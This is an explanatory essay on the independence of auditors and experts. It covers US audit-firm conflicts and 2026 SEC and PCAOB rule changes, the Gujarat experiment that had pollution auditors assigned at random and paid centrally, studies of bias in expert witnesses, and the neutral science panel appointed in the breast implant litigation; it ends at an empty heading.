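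An independence rule like this restricts a company's choice of auditor much more when there are few firms. If each of the other three large firms independently has a 50 percent chance of holding a disqualifying contract, the company has a 50 percent chance of having at most one eligible firm (1/8 for none plus 3/8 for exactly one). With eight other firms, that chance falls to 9/256, or about 3.5 percent.

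Hohl described a company whose chairman and an audit committee member had complained publicly that independence restrictions left it without a choice of auditor. But companies create part of the shortage themselves when they buy consulting from every large firm. An audit committee can prevent this by keeping at least one firm free of work that an auditor is banned from doing for its client.

The situation in the last row of the table may become more common. According to The Dig, all the large firms promote software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for automating audits, and have signed alliances with these companies to market it to consulting and tax clients. A firm could not normally audit a company it has such an alliance with.

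### Consulting fees, long tenure and rotation

Researchers cannot easily tell from company accounts whether consulting fees make auditors more lenient. A company that is merging or in trouble may buy more advice, and its accounts are also harder to audit. A researcher who simply compared companies would blame the consulting fees for errors that the merger or trouble had caused. Because of the bans, recent data also contain little on the services most likely to compromise an auditor.

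Long relationships between companies and their auditors are also hard to study. A company may have kept the same firm for 30 years because the firm is lenient, or because the company is honest and the audits have gone smoothly. Companies that often change auditors may do so after disputes, which would leave their new auditors with accounts that are harder to audit.

A long relationship could also improve some parts of an audit while harming others. A new auditor doesn't know a company's weak spots, but she has no ties to its managers. The expected error is again squared bias plus variance. In an invented example, an auditor's variance is 64/*n* in her *n*th year, falling as she learns the business, while her bias in the company's favour grows by a fixed amount each year.

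| Year with the client | Error if bias grows by 1 a year | Error if bias grows by 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 30.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 37.8 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 106.4 | 31.4 |

The first year is worse than the fifth in both columns, so frequent rotation has a drawback. But by the tenth year, the auditor whose bias grows faster does worse than a newcomer. A good time limit depends on how fast auditors learn and how fast they grow sympathetic to the client, and both probably vary between companies.

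Rotating partners preserves much of the knowledge about the client, because the new partner takes over her firm's files and junior staff. She also shares the firm's interest in keeping the client. Rotating firms weakens that interest, because the firm will eventually lose the client whatever it does, but the new firm starts without most of the old firm's knowledge.

In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. James Doty, then its chairman, said that inspectors were still finding "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors. Richard Hatfield, a professor at the University of Alabama, and his colleagues had compared firm rotation with partner rotation, and he told Treasury & Risk that there was little to gain by switching to firm rotation. Their comparison is some evidence against the change, but not enough to settle the matter. The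 United States still requires only partners to rotate.

The European Union went further in 2016, when it began requiring banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm, generally after ten years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The rule breaks up very long relationships but does not add new firms to the market. A multinational leaving one of the Big Four usually has only the other three to consider, minus any that sell it services an auditor may not provide. Joint audits are a more promising response to concentration, because a smaller firm can learn a large client's business while a larger one shares responsibility for the result.

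Firms also break the existing rules. The Dig reports that KPMG paid $8.2 million in 2014 over banned services, including bookkeeping for affiliates of audit clients, and that PwC paid $7.9 million in another independence case in 2019. EY received a six-month ban on new business because of its commercial alliance with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. These cases show that large firms sometimes put other income ahead of their independence, but not how often, since regulators find only some violations and, McKenna believes, drop many of the cases they open.

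### The SEC's plan to revise the rules

The SEC eased Rule 2-01 in 2020. Its *Qualifications of Accountants* said the aim was to focus on the relationships most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), an article from the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, objected that the SEC had ignored whether firms were complying with existing rules. It called for stronger rules and more accountability for violations.

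In May 2026 Hohl proposed a further change, saying the PCAOB could revise or rescind the temporary ethics rules it had adopted more than two decades earlier, because they conflicted with newer SEC requirements. "They don't need their own rules," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB had taken these rules from the accounting profession's association, which wrote most of them in the 1980s and 1990s.

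Hohl denied wanting to weaken auditor independence, telling a conference in June that "nothing could be further from the truth". He planned to start by updating the SEC staff's published answers to common questions, which had last changed about six years earlier. The next steps, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), were to work with the PCAOB on its rules and then possibly revise the SEC's own. The center represents audit firms, and Hohl told its audience in July that the SEC would not propose new rules before 2027.

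He gave several reasons for the review. Companies increasingly use AI in their financial reporting, and an audit firm's business partner may rely on one of the firm's audit clients to deliver a service. Private equity funds have also been buying smaller accounting firms, some of which then stop auditing public companies because the work costs too much. If that continues, the number of firms that audit public companies will fall further.

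McKenna replies that regulators use the same arguments every time the large firms want new sources of income. She worries most about tax services. In 2005 the PCAOB banned auditors from charging public clients contingent fees for tax work, which are fees that depend on the result, such as a share of the tax saved. She argues that scrapping the PCAOB's rules would be the easiest way to bring such fees back.

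This part of her case seems overstated. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* also lists contingent fees under Rule 2-01, so the ban would probably survive unless the SEC changed its own rule. The PCAOB's limits on selling aggressive tax shelters are less certain to survive. Merging two sets of rules makes sense if they contradict each other, but the regulators should first identify each protection that exists only in the set they plan to drop.

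McKenna also objects to who is making the decision. Hohl, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis and the chairman of the board that sets US accounting standards now hold three of the most senior posts in US accounting regulation, and all three are retired EY partners. The shortage of experts without ties therefore affects the regulators as well as the auditors. Their careers do not prove that these officials favour the large firms, and an official who has never run a major audit might miss how firms get around the rules.

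In August, the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

### An outside reviewer for the largest firms

In May 2024 the PCAOB tried to put an independent reviewer inside the largest audit firms through QC 1000, a new standard for how firms must check the quality of their own work. The standard required any firm that audits more than 100 issuers to appoint at least one outside reviewer, who could not be a partner or employee or have any other relationship that would interfere with her judgment. Each year she would assess the main judgments behind the firm's evaluation of its quality controls.

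The SEC approved the standard that September by three votes to two, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. Commissioner Peirce (2024), who dissented, agreed that "troublingly high audit deficiency rates" had justified an overhaul but thought the PCAOB had cut the process short.

Audit firms then reported trouble filling the role. Some candidates feared lawsuits, and the CAQ told the PCAOB that mid-sized firms had found few people who were interested, qualified and free of conflicts. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop the requirement, saying it had been harder and more expensive to meet than expected.

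The shortage is plausible, because people who understand a large audit firm's quality controls have usually worked for one. But the standard needed very few of them. Only 13 firms were large enough to face annual inspection in 2026, so 13 reviewers could have been enough. Nine of those firms already had an independent person in an advisory role, though some said that the new job was different and would require another appointment. British audit firms also manage to find outside members for their governance bodies, whose duties are broader. The PCAOB compared what such people earn:

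| Role | Average annual pay |
|---|---|
| Outside member at a British Big Four firm | $180,850 |
| Outside member at another large British audit firm | $110,364 |
| Outside director of a company in the S&P 500 | $336,352 |

Even at the highest of these rates, one reviewer for each of the five largest audit firms would have cost less than $1.7 million a year in total. That figure excludes support staff and insurance, and American reviewers might demand more because lawsuits are more likely in the United States. It is still a small sum for firms that audit 98 percent of the market by value.

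The benefit is harder to estimate. The PCAOB found no research on outside reviewers at audit firms, so it looked at studies of independent directors on company boards. Several linked independent directors to better financial reporting or company performance, but some earlier work linked them to less competent oversight. These studies are only a rough guide, because a director's job is much wider than the reviewer's would have been.

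The PCAOB also considered keeping the requirement only for firms with more than 500 issuers. Board member George Botic favoured this option, according to *PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback* (Ho, 2026). Jeffrey Mahoney of the Council of Institutional Investors, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisers, argued that the PCAOB had overstated the costs by comparing a narrow role with much broader ones. He wrote that it may also have understated the benefits by overlooking the spread of private equity ownership, which could increase commercial pressure on audit firms.

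The board voted unanimously on 9 September 2026 to drop the reviewer (PCAOB, 2026), although Botic said he was disappointed and doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for the five largest firms. The SEC approved the decision on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026). The rest of QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December, so no firm will ever have to appoint a reviewer under it.

Logothetis defended the decision by arguing that the reviewer might have protected her relationship with the audit firm instead of challenging it, because the firm would have chosen, paid and evaluated her and could have removed her. According to Ho, in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation*, a real safeguard would need someone other than the firm to control her appointment and pay. Logothetis thought this would be difficult to arrange for private firms.

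He argues well against the reviewer role as the PCAOB had designed it, but his argument supports changing who appoints the reviewer at least as much as abolishing the role. It also applies to the audit itself, since a company chooses, pays and can replace its auditor. Regulators could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, an arrangement that researchers have tested in India.

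## An experiment in Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, changed how factories there got their pollution auditors. The auditors already worked in the state, but the factories no longer chose or paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that false findings of compliance fell by about 80 percent.

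### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of the plants most likely to pollute, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as a public company does with its accounting firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the plant and the board. If the report showed a violation, the board could fine or close the plant.

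The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with the European Union's ten-year limit for company auditors. But the plant chose the next firm, so auditors still gained from a reputation for leniency.

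A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

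### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor's fee now came from a central fund raised for the study instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.

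Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat measurement but got no warning of the visits. The colleges were certified to audit a more polluting class of plant, so they had the skills but did not compete with these auditors.

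In the second year, the researchers added bonuses for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000. The accuracy score was the average gap between an auditor's readings and the colleges'. Readings below the colleges' counted as negative and readings above them as positive, so the score mainly measured bias.

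The researchers also needed to know how much the plants in the old system really polluted. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to a sample of those plants too, without telling the auditors. These results did not affect anyone's pay.

### Different readings from the same auditors

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, and that 7 percent were above it. The colleges found 19 percent just under the limit and 59 percent above it.

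| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit for all pollutants, auditors' share minus colleges' share | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Readings can cluster just under a limit without fraud. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. But in either case the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

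The last row of the table, which covers eight air and water pollutants, gives the study's main result. The new system reduced the excess of passing readings by 23.4 points, or 81 percent. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the reduction was still 19 points when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still reported far more plants just under the particulate limit than the colleges did.

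Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked in the new system. The researchers had assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the difference was not due to dirtier plants in the new one. The firms could evidently have reported more violations all along, and did so once the plant was no longer their customer. This is the most valuable finding for a field with few experts, because the regulator got better information without having to find new auditors.

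The comparison has two weaknesses. It follows firms, not individuals, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the plants where it expected checks. The improvement was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared the same firms' readings with the colleges' measurements, which were available for far fewer plants.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.30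 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them stayed above the limit. This fits the way the board punished violations, which made an honest audit most dangerous for the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent.

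The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

In a parallel experiment, the board inspected some plants much more often, but this achieved less than the audit reform. Compliance improved only modestly, and the board had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up, according to the researchers' report to the US National Science Foundation, published by Grantome. The audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, an estimate Duflo and colleagues call tentative.

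### Which changes mattered

All the plants in the new system got the same package of changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some would probably have failed alone. Auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing more work. They could not have afforded the sampling if they had been randomly assigned but paid the old prices. If the board had checked auditors but still let plants choose them, plants would still have had a reason to pick lenient ones.

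The bonuses probably helped. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers had also shown auditors how they scored on their first-year readings, and some may have become more careful once they saw that someone was using the checks.

Bonuses alone are unlikely to explain the auditors' honesty. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it. An auditor who invented all her readings would have lost at most 17,500 rupees in bonus pay, so she would still have saved money. Fear of losing future work or their certificates probably also helped keep auditors honest.

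An Italian reform gives some evidence on random assignment outside this package. In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of municipal budgets and began assigning them at random, according to an early abstract of *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*. Vannutelli (2022) used the reform's gradual introduction to compare municipalities and found that the reform led to lasting improvements in their budget surpluses and debt repayments. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors.

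The gains in Italy were also larger when the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that independence helps more when the auditor is skilled. But Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether auditors' reports became more accurate, so her results cannot replace a separate test of random assignment in Gujarat.

### A truth that others could measure

Without repeat measurements to check the auditors' reports against, the researchers could not have detected false reports or rewarded accuracy. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's proves little, but a pattern across many plants reveals bias. Auditors paid a bonus based on the wrong measure would only learn to match that measure.

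No such check exists for many expert judgments, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks or whether an AI model is safe to release. A regulator can still repeat parts of the work, such as a laboratory test or a calculation, but an expert who wanted to please a client could be accurate on those parts and lenient on the rest.

Gujarat also had enough experts. Dozens of audit firms took part, more firms volunteered than the new system needed, and a separate group of specialists from the colleges checked their work. Random assignment protects the regulator less in a field with only a few firms, because a company can guess who its next auditor will be and may already have ties to all of them.

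Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that other markets may need a different design. A financial auditor takes time to learn a client's books, so they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that large firms in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, though they doubt reputation is enough without regulatory oversight.

The experiment dealt with only one kind of tie, the auditor's hope of being paid and hired again by the plant. It did not test whether random assignment helps when experts own shares in the company or used to work there. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have begun to collude with the people who checked them.

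### The scheme after the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the new system across the state. In January 2015 the board issued guidelines that required random assignment and checks on auditors' work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The announcement called these changes "part of those tested", so the state may not have adopted the whole package.

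Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose the pairings, and plants pay a fixed price (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). According to the researchers' report on Grantome, the state also began to pay auditors centrally.

Random assignment has lasted. Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) summarises a notice that the board would allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization", despite the pandemic. Atmiya University's *Manual for Environmental Audit and Consultancy Cell*, written in 2022 or later, still describes the 2015 scheme as in force. The university, a certified auditor, also sells advice to industry. Unless the board forbids auditors from consulting for the plants they audit, an auditor assigned at random could still go easy on a plant in the hope of winning such work.

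Later evidence on audit quality is less encouraging. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, reports that auditors' air readings did not match data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the audit reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors or published the reports. CAG concluded that these failures defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

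This review does not show that the reform failed, because CAG did not compare the reports with older ones and looked at industries such as power and oil refining, while the experiment had mostly covered small and medium textile plants. The state government also replied that the law limits the concentration of pollutants, not total emissions. But the experiment worked partly because someone checked the auditors' readings, and a regulator that does not pursue obvious gaps gives auditors less reason to be careful. The board was short of staff, with 105 of its 513 posts vacant in 2021.

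India has since copied part of the scheme nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require random assignment of auditors. They also bar anyone who has ever had a financial interest in the project, which would be hard to apply in a field with few experts. But an auditor's duties under the rules include audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company under audit, so it is unclear whether companies can still choose their auditors in some cases. An agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties include no minimum rate of repeat measurements like Gujarat's 20 percent.

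The national rules also don't settle who pays the auditor, leaving the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India needs a central or pooled fund, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on keeping clients satisfied. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the government had developed a complete process for outside audits (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026)).

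## Expert witnesses in court

Gujarat improved its pollution audits by stopping factories from choosing their auditors. US courts mostly let each side in a lawsuit choose its own expert witness, prepare her with its lawyers and pay her. Judges can appoint a neutral expert instead but almost never do, as Robertson and Yokum (2012) note in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*.

The FDA would not normally let a company's current consultant vote on that company's drug, but courts accept that a party-appointed expert works for one side. They expect the other side to expose any bias. When judges disqualify an expert, it is usually for a reason other than working for one side.

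### When a judge disqualifies an expert

In December 1987 a barge sank in the Atlantic after breaking loose from its tug. The barge's insurer, Continental, was disputing coverage with the barge's owners and hired an expert, Richard Vinas. Continental paid him about $8,000 and received two detailed reports. In 1993 it settled with the barge's owners and joined them in a claim against the tug's owners, who then hired Vinas. Continental found out during the trial, and the judge disqualified him.

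On appeal, the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision and set out a two-part test in *Koch Refining Company v. Jennifer L. Boudreaux MV* (1996). A judge asks whether the first client could reasonably believe that it had a confidential relationship with the expert, and whether it gave the expert confidential information. The judge should disqualify the expert only if the party that wants the expert removed proves both points.

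Continental had worked with Vinas over a long period, so it could reasonably expect him to keep its secrets. The parties disagreed about whether he had learned any confidential information, which under the test includes a client's trial strategy and its view of each side's weaknesses, but not purely technical facts. The tug's owners said Vinas knew only about the barge's condition. Continental said its lawyer had explained his entire theory of the case and his trial tactics to Vinas. The trial judge accepted Continental's account, and the appeal court found no clear error in that.

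The test protects the secrets of an expert's former client but does not cover bias towards the current one. A former consultant to a company can sometimes testify against it. An expert on safety helmets had helped the sports company Rawlings plan a testing laboratory, and later worked for a player who sued Rawlings over a head injury. The court let him stay on because Rawlings' lawyer had told him nothing of substance about the case.

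In *Great Lakes Dredge & Dock Co. v. Harnischfeger Corp.* (1990), the Northern District of Illinois relied on that decision in a dispute between two companies whose experts were colleagues. A large bearing on a new dredge had seized, and the dredge's owner used a metallurgist named Leonard to find out why. The bearing's manufacturer hired John Rumbarger, an engineer at the Franklin Research Center who often supervised Leonard there.

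The dredge's owner asked the judge to bar Rumbarger and the whole centre. The judge refused, because Leonard had done his work through another firm and the two men had shared no information. The judge called such overlaps "a fact of life where there is a limited number of experts" and said that cross-examination could deal with any bias. By contrast, the EU's General Court, in the Aplidin case, had treated two professors as drug company employees because of a unit elsewhere in their hospital.

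### Why judges consider scarcity

As a third part of the test, many judges ask whether disqualification would serve the public interest. The Fifth Circuit gave two main reasons against disqualification, which are that parties need access to people with specialised knowledge and that experts need to be able to practise their profession. Courts also worry that a party could pay small fees to experts whose opinions might hurt it, just to stop its opponent from hiring them.

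This tactic would be cheap in a small field. If only 12 people understood a certain type of barge, a party could leave its opponent without an expert by retaining all 12. At the $8,000 that Continental paid Vinas, this would cost $96,000, less than 4 percent of the $2.67 million that the barge's side won.

The two-part test blocks the simplest version of this tactic, because a fee alone does not disqualify an expert. But a party could tell each of the 12 something about its strategy, so judges also consider whether the opponent could have found someone else in time. The tug's owners had more than three years to hire another naval architect, so losing Vinas was largely their own fault. If he had been one of only two or three people able to do the work, the case for keeping him would have been much stronger.

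### How hiring changes an expert's opinion

In real cases, disagreement between the two sides' experts does not prove that being hired changed anyone's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues removed this problem by running an experiment in which they decided which side each expert would seem to work for.

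The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on tests used to assess sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts came back weeks later, met a real attorney and scored the offenders' risk. They all received the same four files, but the researchers had led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

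The 108 experts in the study used two common risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest of several effects was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a gap of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen expert from the other group about 73 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent. Murrie said that not every expert showed a bias.

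Both groups expected payment, so a fee alone cannot explain the difference. The experts seem to have leaned towards whichever side they thought they were on. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes two ways this could happen. An expert may start to feel part of a team, and she may unconsciously give more weight to evidence that supports its case. Telling her to be objective may not help much if she already believes she is.

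Studies of real cases have found similar or larger gaps. In hearings on whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences end, the state's experts scored the same offenders more than 0.83 standard deviations higher on a psychopathy checklist than the defence's experts did (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012, *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*). That gap reflects both the effect of being hired by one side and lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts.

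Robertson and Yokum cite an even bigger gap in asbestos cases. Radiologists hired by plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9 percent of the time, while a supposedly independent panel found them 4.5 percent of the time. Defence lawyers had hired the panel, so its figure is not a reliable measure of how often the plaintiffs' radiologists were wrong. Without a neutral reading, like the engineering colleges' measurements in Gujarat, nobody can tell how far off each group was.

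### Experts who don't know who hired them

When each side presents an expert, the experts' biases may partly cancel out, but the jury also gets a misleading picture of the field. Suppose 45 of 50 specialists think a chemical is harmless and five think it causes cancer. Each side hires someone who agrees with it, and the jury sees an even split.

Lawyers can often find a favourable expert on the first try because they know how experts have testified before. *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, by the law professor Christopher Robertson, cites a study of lawsuits over brain injuries at birth. Only 21 percent of the physicians who frequently testified in these cases split their work roughly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

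In *Blind Expertise*, Robertson (2010) proposed letting litigants hire experts who don't know which side is asking. The litigant would pay an intermediary to choose a qualified expert, perhaps at random from a list. The expert would review the case and write an opinion. If the opinion was unfavourable, the litigant could keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. If it was favourable, the litigant could present it at trial, but would also have to disclose any other blinded opinions it had obtained on the same question.

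The disclosure rule stops a litigant from seeking opinions until one is favorable and then hiding the rest. In the chemical example, the first blinded expert would have only a 10 percent chance of supporting the plaintiff. She could consult more experts, but the jury would learn of each one who had disagreed.

Another law professor, Jonah Gelbach, argued that some litigants would still try again. He reasoned that an unfavourable opinion might do little harm if jurors thought that blinded experts often made mistakes in that direction. Robertson replied that such cases would be rare, and that a litigant with an unfavourable blinded opinion would usually do better to hide it and hire an ordinary expert. In any case, jurors who heard every blinded opinion would not be misled about how many experts had disagreed.

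The plan works only if litigants expect blinded experts to help them win. To test this, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. They randomly varied whether one expert or neither was blinded. With no blinded expert, 46 percent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled or halved the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff, depending on which side she supported, which is equivalent to raising that 46 percent to about 63 percent or lowering it to about 30 percent. She also changed the average damages award by more than $100,000.

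*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* describes later studies in which jurors also found blinded experts more credible. These studies included group deliberations, which the earlier experiment had not reported.

Blinding can make an expert more persuasive without making the expert more accurate. In the staged trial, the researchers had scripted the care as negligent, so a blinded expert for the defence moved jurors away from the right answer. Blinding improves verdicts only if blinded experts are right more often than ordinary ones. Murrie's experiment gives some reason to expect this, because its experts gave different scores depending on who they believed had hired them. But a direct test would have to compare real experts' blinded and unblinded opinions in cases where the answer is known.

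Some litigators dislike the idea. Schachtman Law's *Law Reviews and Altered States of Reality* argues that lawyers need to choose their own experts because not all experts can or will read studies as critically as a lawsuit requires. The article also wrongly says that Robertson would take the choice away from the parties completely, when his plan leaves every litigant free to hire an ordinary expert. The objection about skill is stronger, because the quality of a randomly chosen expert depends on who is on the list.

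Blinding would also leave many of the ties in a small field untouched. An expert who owns shares in a manufacturer can see whose product she is judging, even if she does not know who is paying for her opinion. The intermediary would still have to screen experts for ties, and might find few left to choose from.

### A neutral panel for 27,000 lawsuits

In the 1990s, women in the United States sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the silicone gel had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. One judge, Sam Pointer in Alabama, handled the pretrial stages of more than 27,000 federal cases. In 1996 he decided to appoint a panel of neutral scientists. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied the panel for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

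Pointer wanted experts in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology (the study of joint and connective tissue diseases). He appointed six people, including physicians and a law professor, to find them. The recruiters sold their own shares in the companies involved. Over six months they spoke to hundreds of scientists and spent more than 100 hours searching databases for candidates' publications, past testimony and financial interests.

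The recruiters would not consider anyone who had studied the effects of implants or taken a public position on them, which ruled out many of the people who knew the research best. Many others, especially toxicologists, had worked for one of the manufacturers. One candidate said on the telephone that he had no conflicts. When they asked him to sign a form confirming this, he revealed that a manufacturer had paid him a five-figure sum to testify six months earlier.

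Busy scientists also had little reason to accept. Some distrusted the legal system, and others had commitments for years ahead. All four eventual members refused at least once before agreeing. Checking for conflicts took about half of the recruiters' time.

The recruiters had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the panel took more than two years to produce its report. The parties gave the members over 2,000 documents, and at least one member had not previously reviewed the epidemiological research on implants. After the report came out in November 1998, lawyers questioned the members under oath, first to prepare for trial and then on video for juries to watch. The whole process took more than three years.

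| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the experts and preparing the report | $733,645 |
| Experts' fees and expenses for giving testimony | $206,339 |
| Lawyers to represent the experts | at least $1,157,595 |
| Editing the video testimony, up to December 2000 | $164,945 |

The panel's lawyers cost more than the panel itself. Pointer had appointed them because the scientists knew little about litigation and could not take advice from either side. The total was nearly $2.3 million for four experts' opinions, but only about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases.

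Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had appointed his own advisers for about 70 implant cases. He asked his cousin, a prominent medical school professor, to find them. The four advisers finished in about four months. The process cost about $76,000, which was much less in total but more than $1,000 per case. Jones saved time partly by limiting how much the parties' lawyers could question the advisers.

Even this modest search turned up too few suitable experts. Jones wanted advisers who had not taken sides, but a prominent local rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the other rheumatologists in Oregon had endorsed his statement. Jones therefore had to look outside the state. A rule like his excludes the most people when experts in a specialty largely agree, whether or not their view is right. Jones also found no suitable toxicologist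 and appointed a biochemist instead.

### The tie that screening missed

Pointer's panel found no good evidence that implants caused the diseases. While questioning the panel's members in early 1999, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one member had undisclosed dealings with a manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified him as Peter Tugwell, a Canadian rheumatologist, and the company as Bristol-Myers Squibb.

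Tugwell had asked several companies to support a medical conference that had nothing to do with implants. When he was a candidate, he had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one defendant but not $500 from another. He had also received $750 for attending a half-day meeting. The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that he had signed an agreement with Bristol-Myers Squibb in December 1998, after the panel reported, for a study of an arthritis drug at his hospital. The company said its dealings with him were minimal and proper. A statistician who had helped Tugwell with his part of the report was doing work funded by one of the company's foreign subsidiaries, and nobody had checked the statistician's ties.

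The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove all four members and withdraw the report. He refused, and found that Tugwell's work had been "impartial, unbiased, neutral, objective". The conflict form had told members to notify the recruiters of any new ties, but the recruiters had since disbanded. Pointer had also deliberately allowed members to deal with drug companies on subjects other than implants. He wrote that disqualifying people for any such contact would have ruled out many of the academics best able to do the work.

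However, Pointer accepted that there was at least an arguable appearance of bias, and he refused to stop the plaintiffs' lawyers from asking about it. Tugwell wrote that he might resign if they asked, but he eventually answered all their questions on video. Jurors could then have decided how much the payments mattered. In the Hopveus case, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out experts with conflicts altogether, partly because the panel's discussions were confidential.

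Pointer's decision seems reasonable because the payments were so small and unrelated to implants. His screening process was harder to defend, because the recruiters had questioned hundreds of scientists about past ties but nobody was assigned to check for new ones during the panel's three years of work. Hooper and colleagues recommended that future courts set up a way to report such ties and screen anyone who helps the experts.

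### What the panel changed

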